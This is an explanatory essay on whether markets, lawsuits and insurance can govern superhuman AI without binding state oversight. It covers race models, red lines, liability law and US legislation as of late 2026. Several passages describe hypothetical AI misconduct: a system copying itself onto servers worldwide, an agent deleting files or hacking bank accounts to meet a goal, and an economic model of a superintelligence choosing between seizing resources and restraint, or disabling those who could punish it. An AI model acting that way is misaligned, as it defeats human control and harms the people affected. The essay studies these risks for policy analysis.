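# Whether markets can govern superhuman AI without mandatory state oversight

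## What is meant by markets, state oversight and red lines

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and still make most of the decisions about what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The debate over market governance is about whether that can continue as the systems become more capable than people. One side holds that the pressures any company faces will keep developers careful enough, because customers can leave, investors can sell, injured people can sue and insurers can refuse cover. The other side holds that those pressures are too weak to prevent the largest harms, and that the state has to set limits that bind companies whether or not they agree.

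Each view has powerful supporters in the United States. President Donald Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), while Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that Congress has an obligation to legislate. Many heads of AI companies said in the autumn of 2026 that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, but it remains unclear how much supervision these executives would accept.

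### In what sense AI is superhuman

Most of the laws and bills in this debate concern *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. Legislators usually identify them by the computing power used in training, which a developer can report before anyone knows what the model can do.

"Superhuman" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a system outperforms the best people in one field, as chess programs have done for decades. By late 2026, general-purpose models plausibly do so in parts of mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He worked with Claude, the company's model, and wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long and written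 in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each deduction. Two organisations from the Lean community certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Computer security is a more ambiguous case. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest attack exercise to date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the testers ran the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from assisting an attack. The time taken to build the exercise does not show how long a human expert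 would need to solve it, so the result is better evidence of great skill than of superiority over the best people.

The strong sense, also called superintelligence, means outperforming the best people in nearly all fields. Current systems fall well short of it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real jobs that clients had commissioned from freelancers, and assessors judge whether the results meet the client's standard. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.25% of the projects, as the Uruguayan newspaper El País reported in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*. That is nearly double the 21.25% of Claude Opus 5.5, but still less than half. Even in mathematics and science, human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, as VentureBeat noted in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

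Legislators do not always use the word this way. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the criteria in the bill's definition include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. A system could have all of those abilities and still fail most freelance jobs. People who say that superhuman AI is years away, or that it has arrived, may therefore mean something different from what a bill would restrict.

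### Four arrangements that the debate blurs

"Leave it to the market" can describe several different legal situations.

The most minimal market arrangement is *competition and reputation alone*. A developer whose model causes a scandal loses customers, staff or share value, and the fear of that loss keeps it careful. It may also make voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law obliges it to make or keep. The AI accord that six technology chiefs signed with Trump in September 2026 is one example. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman, the head of the organisation Fathom, argue that self-governance by AI companies has a structural weakness, because the regulator and the regulated party are the same and only damage to reputation enforces anything.

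*Competition backed by courts* adds the threat of a lawsuit. Under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, a developer owes others a duty of reasonable care, and plaintiffs are already suing over chatbots that they say facilitated self-harm. The developer can build what it likes, and no official inspects the model before release, but it may have to pay damages later. The state is already involved in this arrangement, since legislators and judges write the liability rules and public officials enforce the judgments. But courts act only after somebody brings a case, usually after somebody has been hurt.

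In a *market that the state creates by command*, the law requires developers to buy a service and private firms compete to supply it. With compulsory motor insurance, for example, drivers must have a policy, but the insurer decides what a careless driver pays. Auditing can work in a similar way. Hadfield and Freedman favour "independent verification organisations", private bodies that test AI systems against outcomes the government has defined, under a licence that the government can withdraw. Fathom promotes this design, so Freedman has a stake in it. They cite American stockbroking as a precedent, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit, regulates thousands of firms under a federal agency's supervision.

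Finally, under *direct prohibition with a power to stop a model*, the law forbids something outright, and an official can issue a stop order, a legally binding order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use. The developer cannot avoid the limit by paying damages or a higher premium. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce this power in an emergency. Existing law can sometimes serve a similar purpose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in June 2026 the federal government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

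"Without mandatory oversight" covers competition and reputation, whether or not courts back them, and excludes prohibition. Much of the dispute comes from people classifying markets created by state mandate differently. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as market mechanisms, but adds that policy interventions may be instrumental in building them. An opponent of regulation and a supporter of compulsory audits could both cite it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) more directly gives markets a key role in spreading audits and treats a legal mandate as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak. It also concedes that a mandate could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety.

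*Mandatory oversight* here means duties set by law, checked by someone with legal power to inspect, and backed by penalties or the power to stop a model. Whether licensed verification counts depends on how the law uses it. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer that submits to a licensed verifier took reasonable care, though a plaintiff could rebut this. A developer that doesn't submit breaks no law, so the bill creates an incentive rather than a duty. If a government instead allowed only verified models onto its market, a possibility Hadfield and Freedman also raise, the same verifiers would provide mandatory oversight.

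Compulsory insurance is harder to classify. The law requires developers to hold a policy, but an insurer is concerned with the claims it may have to pay, and it can inspect only what the contract or the law allows. A state that requires insurance without giving anyone a right to inspect therefore provides little oversight. Government procurement is also hard to classify. An agency that buys only from audited developers acts as a demanding customer, and developers that do not sell to the government can ignore its requirements.

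### External costs and the information gap

The case for going beyond competition begins with *external cost*, a loss that the price does not reflect because it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Suppose criminals rent a model and use it to break into a hospital's records. The developer earns its fee, but the hospital and its patients, who took no part in the sale, bear the loss. The Straits Times reported that attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Whatever the attackers paid for their tools is very unlikely to have included the cost of the clean-up.

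A developer that considers only its own profit will spend on safeguards until another dollar spent no longer brings in a dollar of sales or saves a dollar of its own losses. It does not count the hospital's losses. Competition can make matters worse, because a developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose business to a rival that does not. Hadfield and Freedman give this as one reason for baselines that apply to everyone, because such baselines protect a responsible company from a less careful one.

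If a court makes the developer compensate the hospital, the developer bears the loss and has a financial reason to invest in safety, so the state does not necessarily have to forbid anything. How well an arrangement works depends on how much of the loss it can shift back to the developer, and whether it can do so before the harm becomes irreversible.

The *information gap* is the difference between what a developer knows about its model and what everyone else can find out. The developer has the training data, the internal test results and the record of things that went wrong before release. Customers, insurers, courts and officials mostly have what it chooses to publish. Defenders of markets cite this gap as a reason to keep officials out, arguing that people who do not understand a technology write poor rules for it slowly. The gap also handicaps markets, because customers cannot penalise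 a developer for dangers they cannot see, and insurers cannot price those dangers.

Developers also lack some of the knowledge that regulators lack. UK AISI observed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra carrying out original security research on their own, behaviour it had not seen before, and believes their capabilities probably exceed what it has reported. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. A disclosure law can get a company's knowledge to a regulator, but someone has to run new tests to learn what neither of them knows.

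### What a red line has to settle

A *red line* is a limit on AI development, behaviour or use that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, officials weigh risks against benefits and may decide that a risk is worth taking. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society popularised the term with their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Some of its examples limit what people may do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others limit what a system may be able to do, such as copying itself or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. The organisers do not endorse any particular list and leave the exact wording to scientists and diplomats.

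They do say that a treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it. The same needs arise in national law, so any red line must specify what is forbidden, how to find breaches, and who acts on them.

A red line needs to be more than a slogan. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them. A legislator has to decide whether "immediately" means seconds or hours, and whether a system counts as terminated if a copy survives on a rented server. Somebody has to test the shutdown to find a breach, preferably before an emergency. And if only the developer can shut the system down, an official who wants to act in an emergency depends on the company's cooperation.

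Companies, as well as states, can set red lines. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as the campaign quotes it, the company must halt further development of a model above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This red line is also a voluntary commitment, because OpenAI wrote the limit, tests its own models against it and decides what to do about the result.

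Not every binding rule contains a red line. American frontier AI bills typically define *catastrophic risk* by a threshold of harm, which CSIS puts at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In the state laws that have passed, the threshold mainly determines which dangers a developer must assess and plan for. A developer can comply by publishing a plan and following it, without any official deciding that a given capability is too dangerous to build.

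### Where the law stands in December 2026

No US federal statute requires frontier developers to test or limit their models to guard against catastrophic risk. The federal government relies instead on the voluntary accord and on agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examine models before release. California, New York and Illinois have approved laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois also requires third-party evaluation. EU law goes further than federal or state law. It bans some uses of AI outright and imposes duties, enforceable since August 2026, on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

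The federal position may change because Democrats, many of whom want binding rules, won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and its rivals will have to reintroduce them. The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports among the leading proposals, but finds no consensus on which could reach a final text.

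The Democratic majorities are large, but not large enough to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump can then veto the bill. He has promised to become "Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives if every member voted. A binding federal law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 therefore needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override him.

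Legislators also have to decide whether federal law should override state law, which is known as *pre-emption*. The administration has tried to displace state AI rules through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast explained in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

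## Working out which harms commercial incentives cover

A binding rule adds little where a company would have taken the same care for its own sake. To decide what to regulate, a legislator therefore needs to know, harm by harm, what a developer would do if it considered only its own profit. Four questions go a long way towards an answer:

- *Who bears the loss?* A developer has a direct reason to prevent losses that come back to it through refunds, cancelled contracts or damages, but not external costs.
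- *Can buyers see the danger beforehand?* If they can, some will pay more for the safer product.
- *Does a rival gain by skipping the precaution?* Some precautions delay a release, but others are cheap or make the product better.
- *Can anyone undo the harm?* Markets improve products by trial and error, which only works if people survive the errors and can learn from them.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two competing AI firms using much the same factors: the share of the harm that a firm pays for, the quality of testing before release, the advantage of being first, and whether an unsafe product can be withdrawn. The table applies the questions to four harms.

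| Harm | Who bears the loss | Can buyers see it beforehand? | Does a rival gain by skipping the precaution? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in a paid product | The customer, then the developer through cancellations | Often, in a trial | Only briefly | Usually |
| A leak of a client's data | The client, the developer and the people in the records | Partly, through a security audit | Yes, until there is a leak | No, but money compensates for much of it |
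| A cyberattack on outsiders | Mostly the victims | The victims are not buyers | Yes | In part |
| Severe loss of control | Potentially everybody | No, and the developer may not see it either | Yes | Possibly not |

Commercial pressure is strongest against wrong answers. A law firm that wants a tool for reviewing contracts can try it on old contracts whose problems it already knows, and cancel if the tool misses them. A supplier that skimps on testing saves money until the renewal date, then loses the customer. The pressure is weaker when an individual asks about a medicine, because they often cannot check the answer and may not recover from a wrong dose.

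A clinic that hands patient records to an AI company can demand a security audit and write damages into the contract. Its patients have no contract with the AI company, and nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. But the number of records roughly limits the loss, and a large developer can usually afford to pay it. Contracts and courts can therefore cover most of this harm, as long as someone traces the leak.

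In a cyberattack, the attacker may be the developer's own customer. Such a customer can see what each model will do and picks the one with the weakest safeguards. Safeguards also block some legitimate requests from security professionals, so a developer that loosens them pleases honest customers as well as criminals. Bad publicity gives developers a reason to keep safeguards strong, but only if investigators can tell which model the attacker used.

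*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and the developer cannot reliably stop it. A limited case is much like a wrong answer. If an agent ignores its instructions and deletes a customer's files before anyone can intervene, the customer leaves. But in a severe case, such as a system copying itself onto servers around the world, the loss could fall on anybody and may be irreversible. No customer would have discovered the danger in a trial, and the tests that might have caught it take time, which a rival can use to get ahead.

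### A developer that does better by not waiting

A hypothetical developer is worth $500 billion and has an annual turnover of $40 billion. It has finished a new model, and its safety team asks for more time to test it. Waiting would cost the company $5 billion but would cut the chance that the model causes a $5 trillion catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.1%.

For society, the delay is worth 0.2% of $5 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice its $5 billion cost. But the developer's shareholders cannot lose more than the company, so for them the delay is worth only 0.2% of $500 billion, or $1 billion. The developer therefore releases the model. This can happen even if the managers mean no harm and fully accept the safety team's estimate.

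The result depends most on the cap on the developer's losses. The developer would wait only if it stood to lose at least $2.5 trillion, five times what it is worth. A court could order it to pay the full $5 trillion but could not collect more than it has. If anything, the $1 billion figure is too high, since a company that escapes blame loses less than everything. Investors would want the company to wait if they also owned nearly half of whatever else the catastrophe would destroy. But it's hard to imagine any group of shareholders owning that much, and nobody can own shares in the lives lost.

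How much waiting reduces the risk matters as well. If waiting cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save shareholders $5 billion, enough to cover the cost of the delay. If it cut the chance by less than a tenth of a point, even society would be better off with an immediate release. The developer's interest conflicts with society's between those two figures, and nobody can currently measure such small probabilities with confidence. This is a problem for regulators as well as companies. An official who believed that waiting cut the risk by 0.2 points, when the true figure was 0.02, would force the developer to spend $5 billion on a benefit of $1 billion.

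The calculation so far leaves out what customers lose by waiting for a better model, which might help them find drugs or repair software. If the delay cost them more than $5 billion, society as a whole would also prefer the release. Choi and colleagues derive a general condition for a firm without competitors. Its incentives match society's only if the ratio of the harm that others bear to the harm that the firm pays for equals the ratio of customers' benefits to the firm's profits. The hypothetical developer would pay for a tenth of the catastrophe and others would bear the rest, so customers would have to gain $9 for every dollar it earns for its incentives to match society's. Some technologies may benefit customers that much, but the market does not ensure that they will.

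The example also leaves out rivals. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model during the delay, the developer loses business by waiting, and the danger remains.

### How rivals change the calculation

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how a developer's incentive to be careful weakens the more it values arriving first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) develop this into a model of an industry whose firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level.

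Each firm starts with limited resources, such as researchers and computing power, and divides them between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The winner takes a very valuable prize, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, including those that lost the race or never joined it.

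The economists then change the number of firms. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it is built. This reverses the usual case for competition, in which more firms mean better products at lower prices.

A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms in the industry passes a critical point. Beyond that point, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the firms, but they race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether they take part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

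Suppose the invented developer is one of five equally matched firms in a much more dangerous race. Winning would add $200 billion to its value, but there is a 40% chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out all $500 billion of the developer's present value. Even if it were certain to win, it would expect to lose $80 billion, because a 60% chance of gaining $200 billion is worth $120 billion and a 40% chance of losing $500 billion costs $200 billion. With a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected gain falls to $24 billion, so it expects to lose $176 billion overall. But if it drops out and the other four carry on, it expects to lose the full $200 billion. It therefore stays in, although every firm would be better off if they all stopped.

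A chief executive who warns about catastrophe while spending billions on development may therefore be sincere. He may also support industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, as Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out.

In the model, the policies that would help depend on the size of the industry. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can let them invest in safety as well as speed. A blanket restriction on computing power could therefore backfire, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also encourage private firms to slow down. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should respond by slowing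 down too.

### Which results survive a change of model

The claim about commitment matters to the case for markets because it suggests that one responsible company could calm the whole race without a law. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds much less reason for hope. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

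Gan calculates how much a month of delay has to reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For an industry under one common rule, the threshold is *r*, the monthly rate at which investors discount future income, which he sets at 0.25%. For a lab in a race, the threshold is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that it adds. The second comes from the chance of taking the prize from someone else, which cancels out for the industry as a whole, since some lab wins it anyway. With three labs, *κ* at 7.5% a month and *π* at one half, the threshold is 8.3%, or 33 times the industry's.

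In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The rule maximises the labs' combined profits without counting the public's losses. So even a selfish cartel would slow down a great deal, and the racing labs fail to slow down because they harm one another as well as the public.

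These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces that split, so someone who puts the danger at 5% cannot simply scale the results down. The existence of a gap between the two thresholds is better supported than its size, because the gap follows from the labs' sharing the danger while competing for the prize.

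When one lab in Gan's model slows down alone, the others slow down by less, if at all. If there are two labs of equal speed and one slows slightly, the other always slows somewhat. With three labs, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. Otherwise they speed up. A company's promise to slow down could therefore slow a race between two evenly matched firms but do little in a race among many.

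Economic models also differ on whether more firms make a race more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, he gives each additional lab its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed pool. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it exceeds some unknown level. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn is also one of Bueno de Mesquita's colleagues on the later paper, so the difference comes from how the models are set up and not from rival schools of thought. A legislator can rely on the finding that having any rival creates a reason to hurry. It is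 much less certain that six developers are worse than three, which weakens the case for using mergers as a safety policy.

Competition can also make firms too slow to release a technology. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release immediately or spend a period testing first. If the technology is probably safe, each may release early for fear of losing the market. As it becomes more likely to be unsafe, each would prefer the other to go first and reveal the problems, so neither may release even when their joint interest favours it. If it is dangerous enough, both hold back, as they would if they coordinated.

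This gives defenders of markets a reason to think that fear will restrain companies when it matters most. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period, with no further harm. That is realistic for many faulty products, including self-driving cars, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control, because there may be no second period in which to apply what was learned in the first.

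### Customers who pay for reliability

Companies that buy AI do not want systems that ignore instructions, leak secrets or damage their files, and much of the work that prevents these failures also makes dangerous behaviour less likely in general. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is difficult to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident. The race models miss some of this because they treat resources for safety as resources taken away from progress, whereas a developer that learns to make its agents follow instructions makes its product both better and safer.

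The argument holds as long as customers and outsiders want the same thing. Their interests differ when the customer is a criminal or when a precaution has no value in ordinary use. A business that uses a model to answer emails gains nothing from a test of whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and is slightly worse off if the test delays the release.

Rare harms are another problem because customers learn about reliability from experience. A tool that fails once in a hundred tasks soon gets a bad reputation. But if the invented developer released a thousand models, each with a 0.3% risk of causing a catastrophe, about 997 would cause none. A customer who has used such a model for years without trouble has learned almost nothing about the danger. Customers would sincerely think well of the developer, but they would think equally well of it if the risk were ten times smaller.

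*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also points to evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These stories show that pressure to release affects safety teams, but not how much testing would have been enough. The paper also accepts that competition can lead to too much safety research as well as too little, depending on how much companies could earn from other research.

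### Whether fear of catastrophe makes restraint rational

The hypothetical developer can lose only its own value, but the people who run it can lose their lives. If they take that risk seriously, they may not be in the trap that the race models describe.

The trap is usually called a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this as a central belief of people who favour racing, and disputes it, arguing that racing increases the risks for the racer too, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes the opponent more likely to race.

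*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on an online forum, works out when the description fails. Two developers each choose whether to build a superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes, and each scores zero. If one builds alone, there is a probability *q* that it loses control and everyone suffers a catastrophe of size *D*. Otherwise it wins a prize of size *W*. Building alone is worth less than pausing if

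*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, pausing makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to cooperate.

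The formula's result depends on whose gains and losses go into it. Suppose that winning would bring the hypothetical developer $4.5 trillion. The company can lose only $500 billion, so by the formula it should build unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 90%. A chief executive who regards everyone's death as 99 times as bad as winning is good should stop if the chance exceeds 1%. If he ran this company, its decision would depend on how much freedom he had to act against the shareholders' financial interest. At the 0.3% risk that the safety team estimated, even he would build, unless he came to consider the catastrophe more than 330 times as bad as winning is good.

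The assumption that a mutual pause scores zero also fits governments better than companies. Investors have already paid for the expectation of more capable models, so a developer that stops may lose much of its value even if its rivals stop too. A reader of the essay also objected that some leaders may hope for a superintelligence that cures ageing. Winning could give them a vastly longer life, which makes *W* larger and raises the threshold again.

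*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges this more directly. In its model, the risk of catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy and deters no one, however terrible the catastrophe. The essay seems to contradict this, but the two make different assumptions about what happens if one developer holds back. If there are only two developers and each pauses if the other does, a decision to build creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. If several others will build regardless, the danger exists whatever one company decides, so fear of it gives that company little reason to stop. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues describe the same situation in markets above their critical size.

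Even in a stag hunt, mutual racing remains stable. A developer that expects its rival to build does better by building too, since it faces the catastrophe either way and might win the race. The essay concludes that each side would need assurance that the other was complying with an agreement, but that the agreement would not strictly need enforcement because neither side would want to break it. Companies could try to provide that assurance by opening their laboratories to one another's inspectors. The obstacles would include trade secrets and competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. A government could exempt the companies from that law, but it would then be helping to create the agreement, and the public would have to trust a cartel to restrict only what is dangerous.

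The prisoner's dilemma therefore poorly describes two developers who both believe the risk is substantial and can check on each other. It fits the hypothetical developer much better, because that developer estimates a small risk, has limited losses and faces several rivals. The essay's argument is mainly about the United States and China, whose two governments could speak for everybody who matters, whereas no single company can speak for an industry.

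### Whether a superintelligence would have reasons for restraint

An unusual economic argument for optimism concerns the AI system instead of the company that builds it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, assumes that developers have failed and built a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. He argues that it would still be unlikely to take everything from people, because doing so would usually leave it worse off.

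Thompson's example is a system that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If a government can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm from the theft, the threat of punishment is credible and the system buys the zinc. Thompson then asks what protection would remain without that threat.

Suppose no government can punish a superintelligence, but people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less. A system that seized everything would gain once and then lose most of its producers, so it may prefer to take only part of what they make. Even without a rival, a similar incentive remains, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator taxes his subjects instead of taking everything they have.

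The same inequality covers both cases. Let *S* be the gain from taking everything now, *s* the smaller gain in each later period after such a seizure, and *T* the gain per period from taking a moderate share. A number *δ* between 0 and 1 measures how much the system values the next period compared with the present one. Restraint pays if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If seizing everything yields 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxation yields 40 in every period, taxation is worth at least as much overall when the discount factor *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

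In Thompson's last case, the system has only one opportunity to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless the system pays in advance, since it cannot steal zinc they have not yet produced. The system pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they have nowhere to go, and the system cares little about the future.

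Everything after the first case relies on people continuing to produce something the system wants. Thompson defends this with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people because its own computing power has better uses. But people also need land, energy and food, and the system might gain more by using those resources itself. In the inequality, the later gain from seizure would then exceed the gain from taxation. If *s* were 50 instead of 10, *δ* would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible. A patient system would then have more reason to seize everything, because it would collect the larger gain for longer.

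Thompson considers a system that needs nothing from people and harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop if they could define and enforce the agreement at a low enough cost. But they would need to offer something it values, and he has assumed that it needs nothing they own. The model also gives the system no option of disabling the people who might punish it, although a capable system could find that easier than obeying them.

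Some outcomes that count as avoiding catastrophe are still very bad. Thompson accepts that his argument is compatible with slavery, in which a patient owner keeps people healthy because they produce more. By his ranking, people fare best in the first case he considers, where a government can still punish theft. His argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that extinction is inevitable once control has failed, but little reason for a government to give up its power to impose sanctions before that happens.

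## Judging whether lawsuits and insurance can cover the rest

The harms that customers do little to prevent fall mostly on outsiders. The traditional way to make a company careful about outsiders is to let them sue it. If lawsuits made a developer pay for all the harm it caused them, the developer would have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, and no official would have to know which precautions those are.

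Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this approach suits AI better than a tax would. Governments can tax carbon because they know roughly how much harm a ton of it does, whereas nobody can say how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds. But people may be able to trace an AI disaster to the system that caused it, while they can't trace a flood to a particular power station.

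### What a plaintiff has to prove

American tort law already applies to frontier developers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give three cases in which a careless developer could plausibly be liable. A model writes a computer worm during a test and the worm escapes. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. A criminal builds a worm with a model that the developer released without reasonable safeguards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force. American courts ask what practice would have been reasonable, not just what was common, so a developer can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals skip the same test.

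Proving the cause is harder. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Even if she does, a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on this, as they have over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

Lawsuits can also take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before a court issues a ruling that other companies can learn from. A developer may release several generations of models before a court rules on the first.

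Legislators and judges could remove some of these obstacles, though the changes proposed so far would not help someone who never discovers what caused their injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort for a person. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The bill would also stop developers from forcing victims into private arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

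Lawsuits can do some good before a court decides them. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week before releasing the model he used. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The case has already brought the company's testing into public view, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational harm deters companies more than the damages they pay.

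But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for dangers. A developer that investigates a risk creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can later use to show that it knew about the risk. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for frontier AI, because society relies on the developers themselves to discover what their models might do.

### Damages larger than the company

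The limit on what a company can pay is a more fundamental problem. A person or company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Liability gives someone with $30,000 no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm to others than $30,000 of harm, because paying for either would take everything they own.

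Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm *h*, society is best off when the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, a company with assets *y* that are smaller than *h* minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

instead, if it cares only about its average gains and losses. It therefore spends too little, and raising *h* doesn't make it spend more.

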